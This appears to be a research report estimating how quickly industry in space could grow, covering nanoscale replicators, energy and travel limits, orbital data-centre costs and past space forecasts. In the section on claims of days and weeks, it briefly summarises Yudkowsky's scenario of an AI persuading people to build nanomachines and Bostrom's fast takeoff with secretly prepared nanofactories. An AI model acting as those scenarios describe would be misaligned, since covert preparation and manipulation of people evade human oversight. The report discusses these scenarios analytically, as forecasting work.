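An industry that doubles every year, as in the economic models, takes two decades to grow from 1,000 tonnes to a billion. Forecasters who expect days or weeks usually assume molecular manufacturing, a proposed way of building objects in which machines a few hundred nanometres (billionths of a metre) across place molecules precisely. Their figures come from calculations and comparisons with living things, and most cover only how fast such machines could copy themselves once they exist.

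### Why smaller machines would be faster

The engineer K. Eric Drexler popularized molecular manufacturing in 1986 with *Engines of Creation*. Chemists usually make molecules by mixing substances and letting the molecules collide until some react, which a later edition, *Engines of Creation 2.0* (Drexler 2023), describes as handling atoms "in unruly herds". Drexler instead proposed an assembler, a device smaller than a living cell with a robot arm about a hundred atoms long. Conveyors would bring it small groups of atoms, and the arm would press each group into place, following instructions on a molecular tape.

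An assembler could copy itself if it had a tape reader, a chemical processor and a simple computer. Drexler thought the system would need fewer than 150 million atoms, but assumed a billion to be safe. In the passage that Freitas and Merkle reproduce, the assembler's arm places a million atoms a second, roughly the rate at which the fastest enzymes process molecules. A copy would therefore take 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, which is close to the time some bacteria take to replicate.

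Molecular machines are fast because their parts move only short distances. An arm tip moving at one centimetre a second crosses 10 nanometres in a millionth of a second. A factory robot moving at the same speed would need ten seconds to carry a part 10 centimetres. If a small machine and a large one need the same number of movements to build a copy, the copying time is proportional to their length, so a machine a tenth as long can process ten times as much material an hour relative to its mass. Small machines also have more surface for their mass, so they can take in material faster.

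Living things follow a slightly weaker rule, the fourth-root trend in Freitas and Merkle's chart, which covers 126 species and nine machines. The formula is:

replication time in seconds = 1.78 × 10⁷ × (mass in kilograms)^¼

For Drexler's billion-atom replicator, the formula gives a replication time of about 19 minutes. But a smaller assembler that Merkle and Freitas designed would take at least a thousand times longer than the formula predicts for its mass, or at least nine days. They still expect that nanoscale machines could eventually replicate 10 to 100 times faster than living things of the same size.

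A space industry also needs large objects such as mirrors and furnaces. Hall's *Architectural Considerations for Self-replicating Manufacturing Systems* argues that without self-replication, molecular manufacturing could make only microscopic amounts of anything. *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* proposes combining huge numbers of tiny fabricators into one factory that makes human-scale products. Drexler also came to prefer factories, and he and Chris Phoenix argued that fast manufacturing does not need free-living replicators, in a paper announced in the Foresight Institute's *Drexler calms fears of runaway replicators* (2004). Factories that build factories can still double quickly, but if they run on purified chemicals, a space industry would also need mines and refineries that double as fast.

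### Living things as a guide to speed

In their note for Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar describe nanotechnology as the last stage of an industrial explosion, after robot factories, and use animal reproduction to estimate how fast growth could become. Some bacteria double within hours, but Davidson and Hadshar think these may be too simple to build the machines of a modern economy, so they look for the fastest-breeding animals with brains.

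Davidson and Hadshar conclude from animal reproduction rates that "days or weeks" is a reasonable upper bound on how fast the number of robots could double. At 29°C, a fruit fly takes seven days to grow from egg to adult, and a female can then lay up to 100 eggs a day. Two flies could become 202 in eight days, a doubling time of a little over a day. Rats are a more cautious comparison because they are stronger and can do more. In good conditions, their numbers double in about six weeks.

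One reader objected that this was the wrong kind of bound. The reader argued that evolution had no reason to find the fastest possible replicator, just as the cheetah's speed doesn't limit how fast a vehicle can go. If animals can double in days, well-designed machines should be able to do at least as well. The objection is sound, and Davidson and Hadshar call the flies a "proof of concept". Their appendix also goes beyond the bound. It extends experience curves until robots use 5% of the sunlight that reaches Earth, and gets doubling times of a few days in the cautious case, a few hours in the middle case and less than a second in the fastest.

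Flies don't set a minimum speed for industry in space either, because they eat food that plants have already made, and nobody can program them to build a furnace. Another reader suggested breeding masses of small, fast-growing organisms and merging them, by something like metamorphosis, into large biological robots that could build ordinary factories. That might work on Earth, but the Moon has nothing for them to eat. Duckweed is a better comparison, since it runs on sunlight and doubles in about 1.3 to 4.5 days, but it still gets its carbon from the air and its minerals already dissolved in water.

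Armstrong and Sandberg also relied on nature when they chose a 30-gram replicator for their intergalactic probes, partly because a one-gram acorn can grow into a tree that makes more acorns. The 30 grams include the AI and the manipulator arms. Their upper limit was 500 tons, from Freitas's interstellar probe. Their lower limit was the assembler by Merkle and Freitas, at about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ kilograms, but they wrote that there are currently "no engineering pathways" to anything so small.

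The acorn is better evidence for a 30-gram replicator than for fast copying, because an oak usually takes 20 years or more to produce its first acorns. A 30-gram replicator would take about 12 weeks to copy itself if it followed the trend for living things. It would also need 45 doublings to reach milestone B, a billion tonnes of equipment, compared with 20 for a 1,000-tonne seed. The extra 25 doublings would take seven hours at Drexler's speed, but nearly six years at 12 weeks each.

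### What the claims of days and weeks measure

Drexler's own illustration, probably the most dramatic, starts with a single replicator in a bottle of chemicals, which would have 68 billion descendants after ten hours. They would weigh a ton within a day, outweigh the Earth within two, and outweigh the Sun and all the planets a few hours later. By the same arithmetic, they would pass milestone B after about 27 hours. Drexler added that the bottle would run dry long before then, so he was illustrating exponential growth, not forecasting a date. COMPUTE! (1987), a home-computer magazine, retold this with replicators that live on "air or mud" and outweigh the solar system after a couple of days.

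In a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) imagined an AI that can solve the protein folding problem, which means predicting a protein's shape. It designs proteins, orders the matching DNA from commercial laboratories and persuades someone to mix the results. The proteins form a crude nanoscale machine, which builds better ones. Yudkowsky thought this could take about a week, after which the AI could potentially "rewrite the solar system unopposed". He did not say how long that would take.

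Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted the shapes of most proteins well since 2020, but no one has built molecular manufacturing machines. This is only weak evidence against Yudkowsky's scenario, because the AI in it also thinks far faster than people and plans the whole project itself.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a "fast takeoff" as one in which AI goes from roughly human level to superintelligence in minutes, hours or days. In one scenario in the book, nanofactories then spring up all over the globe after a period of secret preparation, but this happens on Earth rather than in space.

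*Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) calculates how fast replicators could consume all life on Earth, a disaster often called grey goo. Freitas found it would take about 20 months if the replicators added only 4°C to global warming.

The clearest claim about the solar system itself comes from an online debate, where one participant thought that mature technology could build a Dyson swarm in less than a year, or perhaps a couple of years. The same participant suggested that machines doubling every month could dismantle Mercury in six months, but that figure relies on the familiar misreading of Armstrong and Sandberg's five-year lag. Starting from one square kilometre of collectors, 55 monthly doublings would take more than four and a half years. Another participant gave an 80% chance that known physics rules out sufficiently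 fast nanobots.

| Source | Starting event | Endpoint | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drexler's 1986 illustration | One working replicator with unlimited chemicals | Copies outweigh the Sun and planets | About two days |
| Yudkowsky | AI that can solve protein folding | Fast nanoscale manufacturing on Earth | About a week |
| Bostrom's fast takeoff | Roughly human-level AI | Superintelligence | Minutes to days |
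| Freitas | Release of working replicators | All life on Earth consumed | About 20 months with 4°C of warming |
| Participant in an online debate | Mature technology | Dyson swarm | Less than a year to a couple of years |

An estimate for space has to include the time to invent the machines, copy them at one site, and carry them to other bodies. Drexler's figure of two days covers only the copying, and Yudkowsky's figure of one week covers the invention but not the travel. The two figures add up to nine days, but that sum leaves out travel, and neither author calculated it as the time needed to transform the solar system.

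### Whether anyone can build the machines

Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that assemblers could not work. He said their fingers would be too fat, because controlling a reaction would mean controlling every atom around the reaction site, and manipulators made of atoms would not all fit into a space about a nanometre across. He also said the fingers would be too sticky, because an atom might bond to the manipulator and not come off.

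Drexler replied that an assembler would not need a finger for each atom. A tool would hold one reactive molecule and bring it to the right spot, where it would react by ordinary chemistry. Enzymes and ribosomes (the structures in cells that build proteins) already join molecules without fingers. In a 2003 debate in *Chemical & Engineering News*, Smalley answered that enzymes work in water, and that chemistry in water can't make steel or silicon crystals. Drexler said his machines would position molecules mechanically, without a liquid. Smalley thought pushing molecules together would rarely produce the intended reaction.

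Experiments have ruled out the strongest version of Smalley's argument. In 1999, Wilson Ho and Hyojune Lee used the tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope to bond a carbon monoxide molecule to an iron atom. In 2003, a team in Japan removed single silicon atoms from a surface and put others back by mechanical force alone. But a replicator would have to perform such steps up to a billion times with almost no errors. A microscope placing one atom a minute would take 1,900 years to place a billion.

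The physicist Richard Jones accepts that nanoscale machines are possible, since cells are full of them, but doubts that they can resemble small factories. In *Soft Machines* (2004), he describes how, at this scale, heat constantly shakes every part, surfaces stick together and materials bend easily. Cells use these conditions when proteins fold themselves and molecular motors move, but rigid gears and arms would have to resist them. Jones has also questioned whether the surfaces of tiny diamond parts would keep their shape, how raw material could enter a machine without contaminating it, and what route leads from today's laboratories to the first assembler.

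A US National Research Council committee reviewed molecular manufacturing in 2006 and concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict its speed, error rate or efficiency. That still seems the fairest judgement, since Smalley did not prove that assemblers are impossible and Drexler's calculations don't show that a complete assembler would work.

Most progress since then has come from softer, more lifelike machines. In 2013, David Leigh's group at the University of Manchester made a molecular machine that joins three amino acids in a set order. It takes hours to make each link, while a ribosome makes 15 to 20 a second. AI has made proteins much easier to design. In 2025, David Baker's group at the University of Washington reported designing working enzymes from scratch for a multi-step reaction. That year, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used an AI model to write whole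 genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. Of about 300 designs, 16 produced working viruses.

Those viruses are AI-designed replicators, but they can copy themselves only inside a bacterium, which supplies the machinery and raw materials. If only lifelike machines turn out to be practical, a space industry would have to keep them warm, wet and fed inside sealed tanks. They could still make useful chemicals, and perhaps extract metals, but they could not spread across bare rock by themselves.

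Estimates of how quickly a superintelligence could close the remaining gap are guesses. One reader of Davidson and Hadshar's note suspected that a superintelligence would need one laboratory and a few days. Freitas and Merkle expected the first simple assembler to be a large device, perhaps a modified microscope with several heads that picks out tiny parts and fits them together one by one. Such a device would lack the speed advantage of small size, so its first products could take a long time to build even if the design was perfect. Better simulations would reduce the number of failed experiments, but nobody has estimated by how much.

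### Limits from energy and heat

Freitas's calculation for Earth shows that heat can make a large difference. He estimated that the simplest replicator able to digest living matter would need about 70 million atoms and at least 100 seconds to copy itself. He called one second "probably unachievable" because faster arms produce more heat and make more mistakes. At 100 seconds per copy, the descendants of one replicator could consume all life on Earth in about two hours if heat and travel are ignored.

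Using a figure from Drexler, Freitas assumed that building a kilogram of replicators gives off about 100 megajoules of heat, as much as burning a little over two kilograms of petrol. The Earth can lose that heat only by radiating it into space, which limits how much mass the replicators can add each day. Once they reach that limit, every doubling takes twice as long as the one before. If the average surface temperature must not exceed 300 K (27°C), they reach it when their mass is only 0.001% of the mass of living things. The last 17 doublings then take seven months instead of half an hour.

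Peter McCluskey replied that replicators could move heat from the places where they feed to places they have already stripped. This would help because hot ground radiates much more heat than cool ground. Better chemistry would help more. Drexler calculated that nearly reversible reactions might waste only 0.1 megajoules per kilogram, though Freitas knew of no design that could achieve this. Freitas and Merkle's figures imply roughly 6 megajoules per kilogram for moving atoms into place one at a time, so most of the heat would come from the chemistry, and improving the arms alone would save little.

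Replicators on the Moon or an asteroid would face a different problem, because ordinary rock contains almost no usable energy. According to Freitas, natural radioactivity in rock supplies hundreds of billions of times less power than nanoscale machines need. They would have to collect sunlight, and the time a machine needs to gather enough energy for a copy would be:

time = mass per square metre of collector × energy per kilogram ÷ power delivered per square metre

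The table is based on one kilogram of machinery per square metre of collector, with constant sunlight and a third of the sunlight's energy delivered as power. The last column uses the high power estimate for the NASA lunar factory, which works out at about 3,600 megajoules per kilogram of new machinery.

| Location | 0.1 MJ per kg | 100 MJ per kg | 3,600 MJ per kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury's distance from the Sun | 33 seconds | 9 hours | 2 weeks |
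| Earth's distance | 4 minutes | 2.6 days | 3 months |
| Middle of the asteroid belt | 27 minutes | 19 days | 1.8 years |

On these assumptions, a system that copies itself in 1,000 seconds at Earth's distance from the Sun would require far more efficient chemistry than any known design uses, or solar collectors hundreds of times lighter. Doubling in days looks possible if molecular manufacturing works at all. These times would be roughly twice as long on most of the Moon because of darkness at night.

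The figures in the middle column may also be too low for factories that mine rock. A commenter on Davidson and Hadshar's note, lorentz manifold, points out that plants get their raw materials from air and water, while a factory that mines rock has to break strong chemical bonds throughout the rock to extract the elements it needs. The commenter also argues that tiny machines lose their advantage when they pile up, because those in the middle cannot easily get rid of heat. Spreading them thinly would solve this. Machines that run only on the sunlight falling on them can't produce more heat than that sunlight carries, so overheating is mainly a danger where collectors beam in extra power, as in the plan for Mercury.

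### Travel between worlds

Even instant copying would leave the journeys. Freitas and Merkle note that a population of replicators cannot grow faster than it can spread, however quickly each one makes a copy. The path to another planet that uses the least energy is half of an ellipse touching both orbits. If r is the other planet's distance from the Sun, measured in multiples of Earth's distance, the journey takes:

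time in years = ½ × ((1 + r) ÷ 2)^1.5

For Mercury, r is 0.387 and the journey takes about 105 days. A trip to Mars takes about eight and a half months, one to an asteroid in the middle of the belt about 15 months, and one to the Moon about three days. Mercury and Earth return to the same alignment about every 116 days, so missing a launch could more than double the time until arrival.

Spacecraft with enough energy can take faster routes. A craft that averaged 100 kilometres a second, six times the speed of Voyager 1, could cover the 92 million kilometres between the orbits of Earth and Mercury in 11 days. It would then have to slow down enough to land. Advanced AI might design engines that could do this, but the 11 days don't include the time needed to build and launch them.

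If people send seeds to many places at the same time, travel time adds to the total only once. A 30-gram replicator that doubled every 2.6 days at Earth's distance from the Sun would reach a billion tonnes in about four months. In the asteroid belt, with a doubling time of 19 days, the same growth would take about three and a half years, including a 15-month journey. Starting with a 1,000-tonne seed would cut the four months to about seven weeks, but only if the industry that built the seed on Earth already had working molecular manufacturing.

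## Cost studies of space business without transformative AI

Even if a self-expanding factory would work on the Moon, someone would have to pay for it. Space economists and cost analysts study what customers might buy from space at roughly today's wages and interest rates, usually over the next 5 to 20 years. Their work gives a baseline for how space business would grow if AI does not transform production. They have studied orbital data centres the most. An orbital data centre is a satellite or group of satellites that runs AI chips on solar power and sends the results to Earth.

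### What an orbital data centre would cost

Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), by Parrack and Moorhouse, compares the cost of a gigawatt of computing (the size of one large AI data centre) on Earth and in orbit. Assuming no transformative AI, they think orbital data centres are unlikely to provide a meaningful share of the world's computing before 2030. They expect orbital costs to match those on Earth within three to five years if SpaceX keeps its Starship rocket on schedule, and think much or even most of the new capacity built in the 2030s could then go into orbit.

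The attraction of space is that a solar panel in an orbit following the line between day and night produces three to five times as much energy as it would at a good site on Earth, and it hardly needs batteries. The price of launch, about $1,500 a kilogram, is the obstacle.

Forethought calculates how far that price must fall. Enough panels like those on SpaceX's Starlink satellites to deliver one kilowatt continuously have a mass of 17.6 kilograms and cost about $1,200 to make. On Earth, solar panels with batteries and a backup gas turbine cost about $5,590 for the same kilowatt. The panels in space are therefore cheaper if launching them costs less than the $4,390 difference, or about $250 a kilogram.

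This threshold makes space look more competitive than it is, because it spreads the whole cost of the equipment on Earth over only five years, the lifetime of the satellites. A solar plant on Earth lasts much longer, and spreading its cost over 20 years would bring the threshold for Starlink-type panels below $100 a kilogram, though lighter panels would raise it again. The comparison of whole data centres spreads these costs over 20 years, so its threshold, also about $100 a kilogram, is the better guide.

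| Type of data centre | Launch price per kg | Cost of 1 GW over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Earth, solar with gas backup | none | $36.8 billion |
| Earth, connected to the grid | none | $37.6 billion |
| Earth, solar and batteries only | none | $42.5 billion |
| Orbit, conservative case | $250 | $48.2 billion |
| Orbit, median case | $100 | $35.0 billion |
| Orbit, optimistic case | $50 | $30.3 billion |

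Each total includes $25.6 billion for computing hardware, which limits how much an operator can save by moving to orbit. Even the optimistic case, in which engineers also cut the equipment's mass by about half, is only 18% cheaper than the cheapest option on Earth.

Apart from chips, launch is the largest cost in orbit, and its price depends on how often SpaceX can reuse each rocket. If a complete Starship costs $90 million to build and flies ten times, launch costs about $93 a kilogram. With 25 flights, it costs about $51. SpaceX has typically reused its Falcon boosters about 15 times, but it throws away the Falcon's upper stage, and Starship's upper stage has to survive a return from orbit that is much hotter than a booster's descent. Starship had reached orbit only twice by December 2026, according to *Starmind* (Canales 2026), a briefing on SpaceX's plans.

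Broken chips are the other large cost. Technicians replace them on Earth, but in orbit they stay broken, and the panels and radiators that served them go to waste. Forethought assumes a failure rate of 9% a year, based on one of Meta's clusters on Earth, though nobody knows the rate in orbit. At 9% a year, a satellite fleet would lose 38% of its computing power in five years, so the model adds 38% to the cost of launch and all hardware except chips.

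Cooling adds less to the cost in this model than many critics expect. The International Space Station's radiators shed about 13 watts per kilogram. Forethought calculates that lighter carbon-fibre panels running at higher temperatures could shed 175 to 360 watts per kilogram, which would keep cooling to between 2% and 5% of the total cost. No one has flown such panels on anything like this scale.

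### Why other analysts expect higher costs

Pacome Revillon, chief executive of the space consultancy Novaspace, told Via Satellite's *Mapping the Future of Space in 2040* (2026) that he expects power to remain at least three or four times cheaper on Earth than in space for the foreseeable future. He thinks orbital data centres may begin to make economic sense in ten years, but expects few large ones, mostly serving governments that need very secure computing.

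His ratio is close to what Forethought's figures imply for today. At a launch price of $1,500 a kilogram, the model's two panel designs would cost about 2.4 and 4.9 times as much per kilowatt as solar with gas backup on Earth. The two sides therefore differ mainly over how soon launch will become cheap.

The consultancy BCG estimates that an orbital data centre would now cost 2.5 to 3 times as much as one on Earth over 20 years. If launch prices fell by two-thirds and satellites became half as heavy, the ratio would still be 1.5 to 1.8. In BCG's most favourable case, which assumes full Starship economics, it would be 1.1 or 1.2.

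Launch makes up only about a fifth of BCG's estimated cost for a data centre in orbit, so even with free launches, one in orbit would cost at least twice as much as one on Earth. Chips make up about half, or $330 million to $375 million per megawatt, which is more than BCG's total for a data centre on Earth. Forethought assumes that computing hardware costs the same in both places, but BCG must be allowing for more chips in orbit, or more expensive ones. That would fit its starting failure rate of 30% and its warning that one fault may force an operator to retire a whole satellite. How long chips survive in orbit may therefore matter as much as the price of launch.

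Slava Turyshev, a physicist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, has also found that chips dominate the cost. In one of his designs, robots replace the computers every four years and keep the solar panels. According to Universe Today's *Can Orbital AI Data Centers Ever Beat Earth on Price?*, this cuts the cargo by 43% compared with replacing whole spacecraft, but it cuts the cost of each calculation by only 10%. One gigawatt would still need 12,000 tonnes of new computers a year, or more than two Starship flights a week.

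Turyshev estimates that an orbital data centre would have a mass of 34 to 59 tonnes per megawatt, according to Universe Today's *The Physics Wall Facing Orbital AI Data Centers*. One of Forethought's scenarios implies about 41 tonnes per megawatt. Launching that mass at today's price would cost about $61,000 per kilowatt. For comparison, *Orbital Data Centers* (2026) estimates that the parts of a data centre on Earth that an orbital one could replace, such as the building, power supply and cooling, cost $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt.

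The links between today's satellites are far too slow for training large AI models, which requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly. Forethought and BCG both expect orbital data centres to begin with inference, which means using trained models to answer users' requests. BCG thinks some customers would pay extra for orbital computing, for instance to keep sensitive data away from foreign networks, and expects orbital data centres to take 10% to 15% of the AI data centre market by 2040.

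### SpaceX's schedule

Elon Musk claimed early in 2026 that space would be the cheapest place for AI "within two years, maybe three". He runs SpaceX, which sells launches and plans to operate the AI satellites. SpaceX was more cautious with investors, warning in its share prospectus that orbital computing and industry on the Moon "may not achieve commercial viability", according to The Star's *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026). US law requires companies to disclose such risks, so the warning is weak evidence that SpaceX expects to fail.

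On 25 November 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) allowed SpaceX to launch up to a million data centre satellites. Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up* (2026) reports that the company must begin by November 2033, launch a tenth of them by 2035 and half by November 2038. Musk expects to be adding one gigawatt of computing power a year, or about 4,500 satellites, by the end of 2027, according to UA.News' *SpaceX could launch $19 billion in chips annually*.

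US regulators currently allow about 145 Starship launches a year. Forethought estimates that these could carry satellites with a total power of about half a gigawatt, so Musk's rate of about one gigawatt a year would need twice as many launches. If each satellite used 220 kilowatts, as UA.News reports, the 100,000 satellites due by 2035 would total 22 gigawatts and take 44 years to launch at half a gigawatt a year. Parrack and Moorhouse think regulators will probably raise the limit. Canales expects a pilot fleet at most. He used to work for Viasat, a satellite company that petitioned the FCC in the case.

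Parrack and Moorhouse's scenarios vary widely. In the slow one, SpaceX launches about four gigawatts of computing in 2031, when data centres on Earth may already use 100 gigawatts. In the fast one, SpaceX makes more than 10,000 launches in 2028, and up to 100 gigawatts of computing are operating in orbit by the end of 2030. The fast scenario already looks unachievable on its original dates, because 2028 is a year away and Starship is barely reaching orbit.

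So far companies have launched only experiments. Newcomer's *The New Space Race* reports that in October 2026 a SpaceX rocket launched a Google satellite carrying four of Google's AI chips, to test how the chips hold up in space.

### Propellant from the Moon and metal from asteroids

Orbital data centres use nothing from space except sunlight. Among the products of space mining, economists have studied rocket propellant most closely. A lunar company could make it by splitting polar ice into hydrogen and oxygen. Earlier studies disagreed about whether lunar propellant could compete with propellant launched from Earth.

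Metzger (2023), in *Economics of In-Space Industry and Competitiveness of Lunar-Derived Rocket Propellant*, finds that the competitiveness of lunar propellant depends mainly on two ratios. The first is the mass of propellant that the mining equipment produces divided by the mass of the equipment itself. The second reflects the extra cost of transporting that equipment to the Moon. For example, if landing a kilogram of equipment on the Moon costs ten times as much as delivering a kilogram of propellant from Earth to a customer in low orbit, each kilogram of equipment must supply that customer with ten kilograms of propellant to cover its own transport, and more to cover the costs of building and operating it and shipping the propellant.

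Metzger, who also led the lunar factory study that starts with 12 or 41 tonnes, compares two ways of getting the ice. The first is to put a tent over icy ground, heat the ground and collect the vapour. Its production ratio is about ten times better than needed to compete even in low Earth orbit, where propellant from Earth has the shortest distance to travel. The second is to strip-mine the icy soil. Its ratio is closer to the threshold but should improve with a few years of experience. Metzger concludes that lunar propellant will be commercially viable and will make everything else in space cheaper, though no one has tried either method on the Moon.

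Cheaper rockets would lower the cost of propellant from Earth, but lunar propellant could still compete because sending mining equipment to the Moon would also cost less. The cost of building that equipment would not fall with launch prices, however, so it would make up a larger share of the cost of lunar propellant.

Even with a competitive price, a space business needs customers. Dallas Kasaboski of the consultancy Analysys Mason told Via Satellite that he finds it hard to imagine a company making money on the Moon without selling to governments. Revillon expects purely commercial business to drive only a minority of lunar operations for at least the next decade.

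Asteroid mining has a further problem if the product is to be sold on Earth. In *A techno-economic analysis of asteroid mining*, Hein, Matheson and Fries (2020) studied water for use in space and platinum for sale on Earth. They found that profits depend heavily on how much material each spacecraft can process, and that platinum profits also depend on how the market reacts to the extra supply. Mines on Earth produce fewer than 200 tonnes of platinum a year, so a single 100-tonne cargo would equal more than half of their annual output and could sharply lower the price.

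### Forecasts of the space economy

Forecasts of a trillion-dollar space economy are mostly about satellites. In *Space: The $1.8 Trillion Opportunity for Global Economic Growth* (2024), the World Economic Forum and the consultancy McKinsey expected the total to grow from $630 billion in 2023 to about $1.8 trillion in 2035, or about 9% a year, which doubles it every eight years. About $755 billion of the 2035 total comes from satellites, rockets and services such as broadcasting and navigation. The rest is revenue that other businesses earn by using satellites, such as ride-hailing firms that rely on satellite positioning. Neither part depends on mining the Moon or asteroids.

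The analysts in Via Satellite count satellites instead of money. About 16,000 now orbit the Earth. Before companies began to plan orbital data centres seriously, Analysys Mason expected 40,000 within ten years. Kasaboski now thinks the number could easily reach 100,000. Revillon's range is 50,000 to 500,000, which means the number would double about every six years at the low end and every two years at the high end. The faster rate matches that of the NASA team's lunar factory, but the satellites would all come from factories on Earth.

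### What transformative AI would change

A company could therefore build a very large business in space without a self-expanding factory there (milestone A). By Turyshev's mass estimates, a million 220-kilowatt satellites would weigh about 7 to 13 million tonnes, or about 1% of milestone B's billion tonnes. If each satellite lasted five years, replacing them would take 10,000 to 17,000 Starship launches a year. A lunar propellant mine would use local material, but in Metzger's model its machinery also comes from Earth, so it would not meet milestone A either.

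These studies give little evidence of how fast space industry could grow after transformative AI, because they hold wages, the cost of capital and demand near today's levels. Wages add to the price of a rocket at every stage, from mining the metal to testing the engines. Forethought treats about $13 a kilogram as a practical minimum for launch, with $6 for propellant and the rest for ground operations. Robots that built the rockets and ran the launch site could bring prices close to that minimum, or below it. At such prices, orbital data centres would easily meet Forethought's threshold, and importing parts would be cheaper for a lunar factory.

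A high cost of capital could still delay space industry. If factories on Earth could double every year, money invested in them would grow 32-fold in five years. A lunar mine that earned nothing for its first five years would have to be worth 32 times its cost by then to be as good an investment. Cheap launches alone might not attract investors to space while growth on Earth was that fast.

Parrack and Moorhouse raise a similar possibility in a footnote to *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?*. They suspect transformative AI would speed up the move to orbit, but say it might delay the move instead. In an industrial explosion, the pressure to grow quickly could lead companies to burn oil and gas on Earth first. The shift to space would then happen much as in their baseline, but only after a large build-out on the ground.

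Demand is the hardest of the three to predict. At $13 a kilogram, launching a billion tonnes would cost about $13 trillion, a little over a tenth of the world economy's current annual output. It would take nearly seven million Starship flights, and making their methane fuel would require more than two years of the world's natural gas production. No business in these studies would need that much equipment. An economy that had doubled several times could afford it, and might then reach milestone B with machinery from Earth before any factory in space could copy itself.

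## The record of past forecasts and space projects

Engineers and companies have published dates for industry in space since the 1970s, and most of those dates have passed. None of the forecasts starts from the arrival of AI, so we can only infer what they imply for the years after transformative AI. But they show which kinds of delay the forecasters overlooked.

### O'Neill's colonies and power satellites

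Princeton physicist Gerard O'Neill gave the most detailed early schedule in *The Colonization of Space* (1974). He proposed rotating habitats at L5, a stable point on the Moon's orbit. An electric launcher on the Moon would throw material into space, so only 10,000 of the first colony's 500,000 tonnes would have to come from Earth. His earliest possible dates were 1988 for a colony of 10,000 people, 1996 for one of 100,000 to 200,000, and 2008 for a full-size colony that could hold up to 20 million.

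A year later, O'Neill proposed that the colonists sell energy to Earth. *Space Colonization and Energy Supply to Earth* (1975), his testimony to a US House subcommittee, describes them building satellites that would collect sunlight in high orbit and beam the energy down as microwaves. The engineer Peter Glaser had outlined such satellites in 1968, according to *Electricity from Space* (2016). Under O'Neill's new schedule, construction would start in 1982. The first colony would take six years to build, and each colony could then build a copy of itself in two. By 1995 the satellites could supply all the new generating capacity that the United States needed.

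That summer a group at NASA's Ames Research Center worked through the plan and arrived at a higher cost and a longer schedule. *Building the Colony and Making It Prosper*, a chapter of the group's report, gives 22 years from approval to a finished colony and a cost of $190.8 billion in 1975 dollars. That was nearly five times the cost of Apollo, which O'Neill had originally aimed to match. His own estimate was $33 billion. The group's colony also needed a ten-million-tonne shield against cosmic rays, with 20 times the mass of O'Neill's entire first colony. At an interest rate of 10%, the group calculated benefits of $1.02 for every dollar spent, compared with O'Neill's $2.70.

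Other estimates of the date varied just as much. *A Systems Design for a Prototype Space Colony*, a design from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), allows 16 years. *A Survey of SPS* (1976) reports that NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center was planning for a first colony in 2000, while NASA headquarters expected one about 20 years later. O'Neill (1976), writing in *The Futurist*, gave 1990 for his first colony, which was 14 years away, as it had been in his 1974 estimate.

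The most precise dates came from a later NASA summer study, in 1977. In *Habitat and Logistic Support Requirements*, Vajk, Engel and Shettler scheduled the first crew to begin landing on the Moon shortly after sunrise on 4 March 1987 and the launcher to start work on 1 June. They called the dates "purely hypothetical", but they assumed that the Space Shuttle would fly 30 times every six months from about 1985.

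The Shuttle never flew more than nine times in a year. NASA's own traffic model, which the MIT design used, had five orbiters making 582 flights, or about 117 each. They made 135 between them over 30 years, and the busiest flew 39 times. The cost was even further from the plan. O'Neill had assumed that delivering freight to L5 would cost $425 a pound, or about $7,000 a kilogram in today's money. The Shuttle ended up costing around $54,500 a kilogram just to reach low orbit, and the Ames group had calculated that each kilogram at L5 requires about four in low orbit. On that ratio, freight carried by the Shuttle would have cost roughly 30 times what O'Neill expected. (He had planned to use a cheaper cargo rocket with the Shuttle's engines, which NASA never built.)

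The power satellite project ended before any of this could delay it, as Michaud (1986) describes in *Reaching for the High Frontier*. In 1977, Senator William Proxmire promised "not one cent for this nutty fantasy." The White House ruled out any new space project on the scale of Apollo in October 1978, and removed the satellites from its budget in January 1980. A joint study by NASA and the Department of Energy found no major scientific or technical barrier to the satellites, but concluded that the country's existing energy options looked adequate. In 1981, the National Academy of Sciences advised spending nothing on their development for a decade.

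Electricity demand also grew more slowly than the planners had assumed. The Ames group expected growth of 5% a year, but US electricity sales grew by less than 3% a year between 1975 and 2000. Isaac Asimov also chose too early a date, although he allowed 50 years. According to The Space Review, he wrote a story for *National Geographic* in 1976 about a visit to a colony at L5, set in 2026.

### The lunar factories of 1980 and 2013

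The NASA team that designed the 100-tonne lunar seed in 1980 gave no landing date, but thought laboratory work on a simple self-copying machine could begin immediately. Freitas and Zachary wrote a year later that existing automation technology made it feasible to design the lunar factory. If a seed had landed in 2000, it would have been producing a million tonnes a year by 2020, according to the team's growth table.

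NASA did not fund the programme. The related plan in *Automated Space Manufacturing Facility* (1982) for a factory in Earth orbit relied on the Shuttle for its early supplies. Progress on the four tests that the team proposed has been slow even on Earth. In 2005 researchers at Cornell University built small robots out of cubes. The robots could assemble copies of themselves when people supplied more finished cubes, which roughly meets the first test. No one has passed the fourth, which requires a machine to start with ore and soil. *self assembly and repair for in situ resource utilization* (2026) describes many experiments on parts of the problem, but notes that self-assembly and self-repair in space "remain undeployed at scale".

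Metzger and colleagues said in 2013 that work on their smaller seed could begin immediately. They thought the trends in robotics and 3D printing, where most of the needed advances lay, were good enough to make their scenarios "not too optimistic". If work had started then, their roughly 20-year process would have finished in about 2033.

Thirteen years later, nobody has landed the first set of equipment. Robots and printers have improved roughly as hoped, but the lunar programme has not kept up. The first set has a mass of 7.7 tonnes, while the commercial landers that reached the Moon in 2024 and 2025 carried payloads of around 100 kilograms, and two of the three fell over. Any factory that depends on polar ice also requires prospecting first. NASA cancelled VIPER, a rover meant to look for ice near the south pole, in July 2024 after spending about $450 million on it, then hired Blue Origin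 in September 2025 to deliver it in 2027.

### Asteroid mining companies

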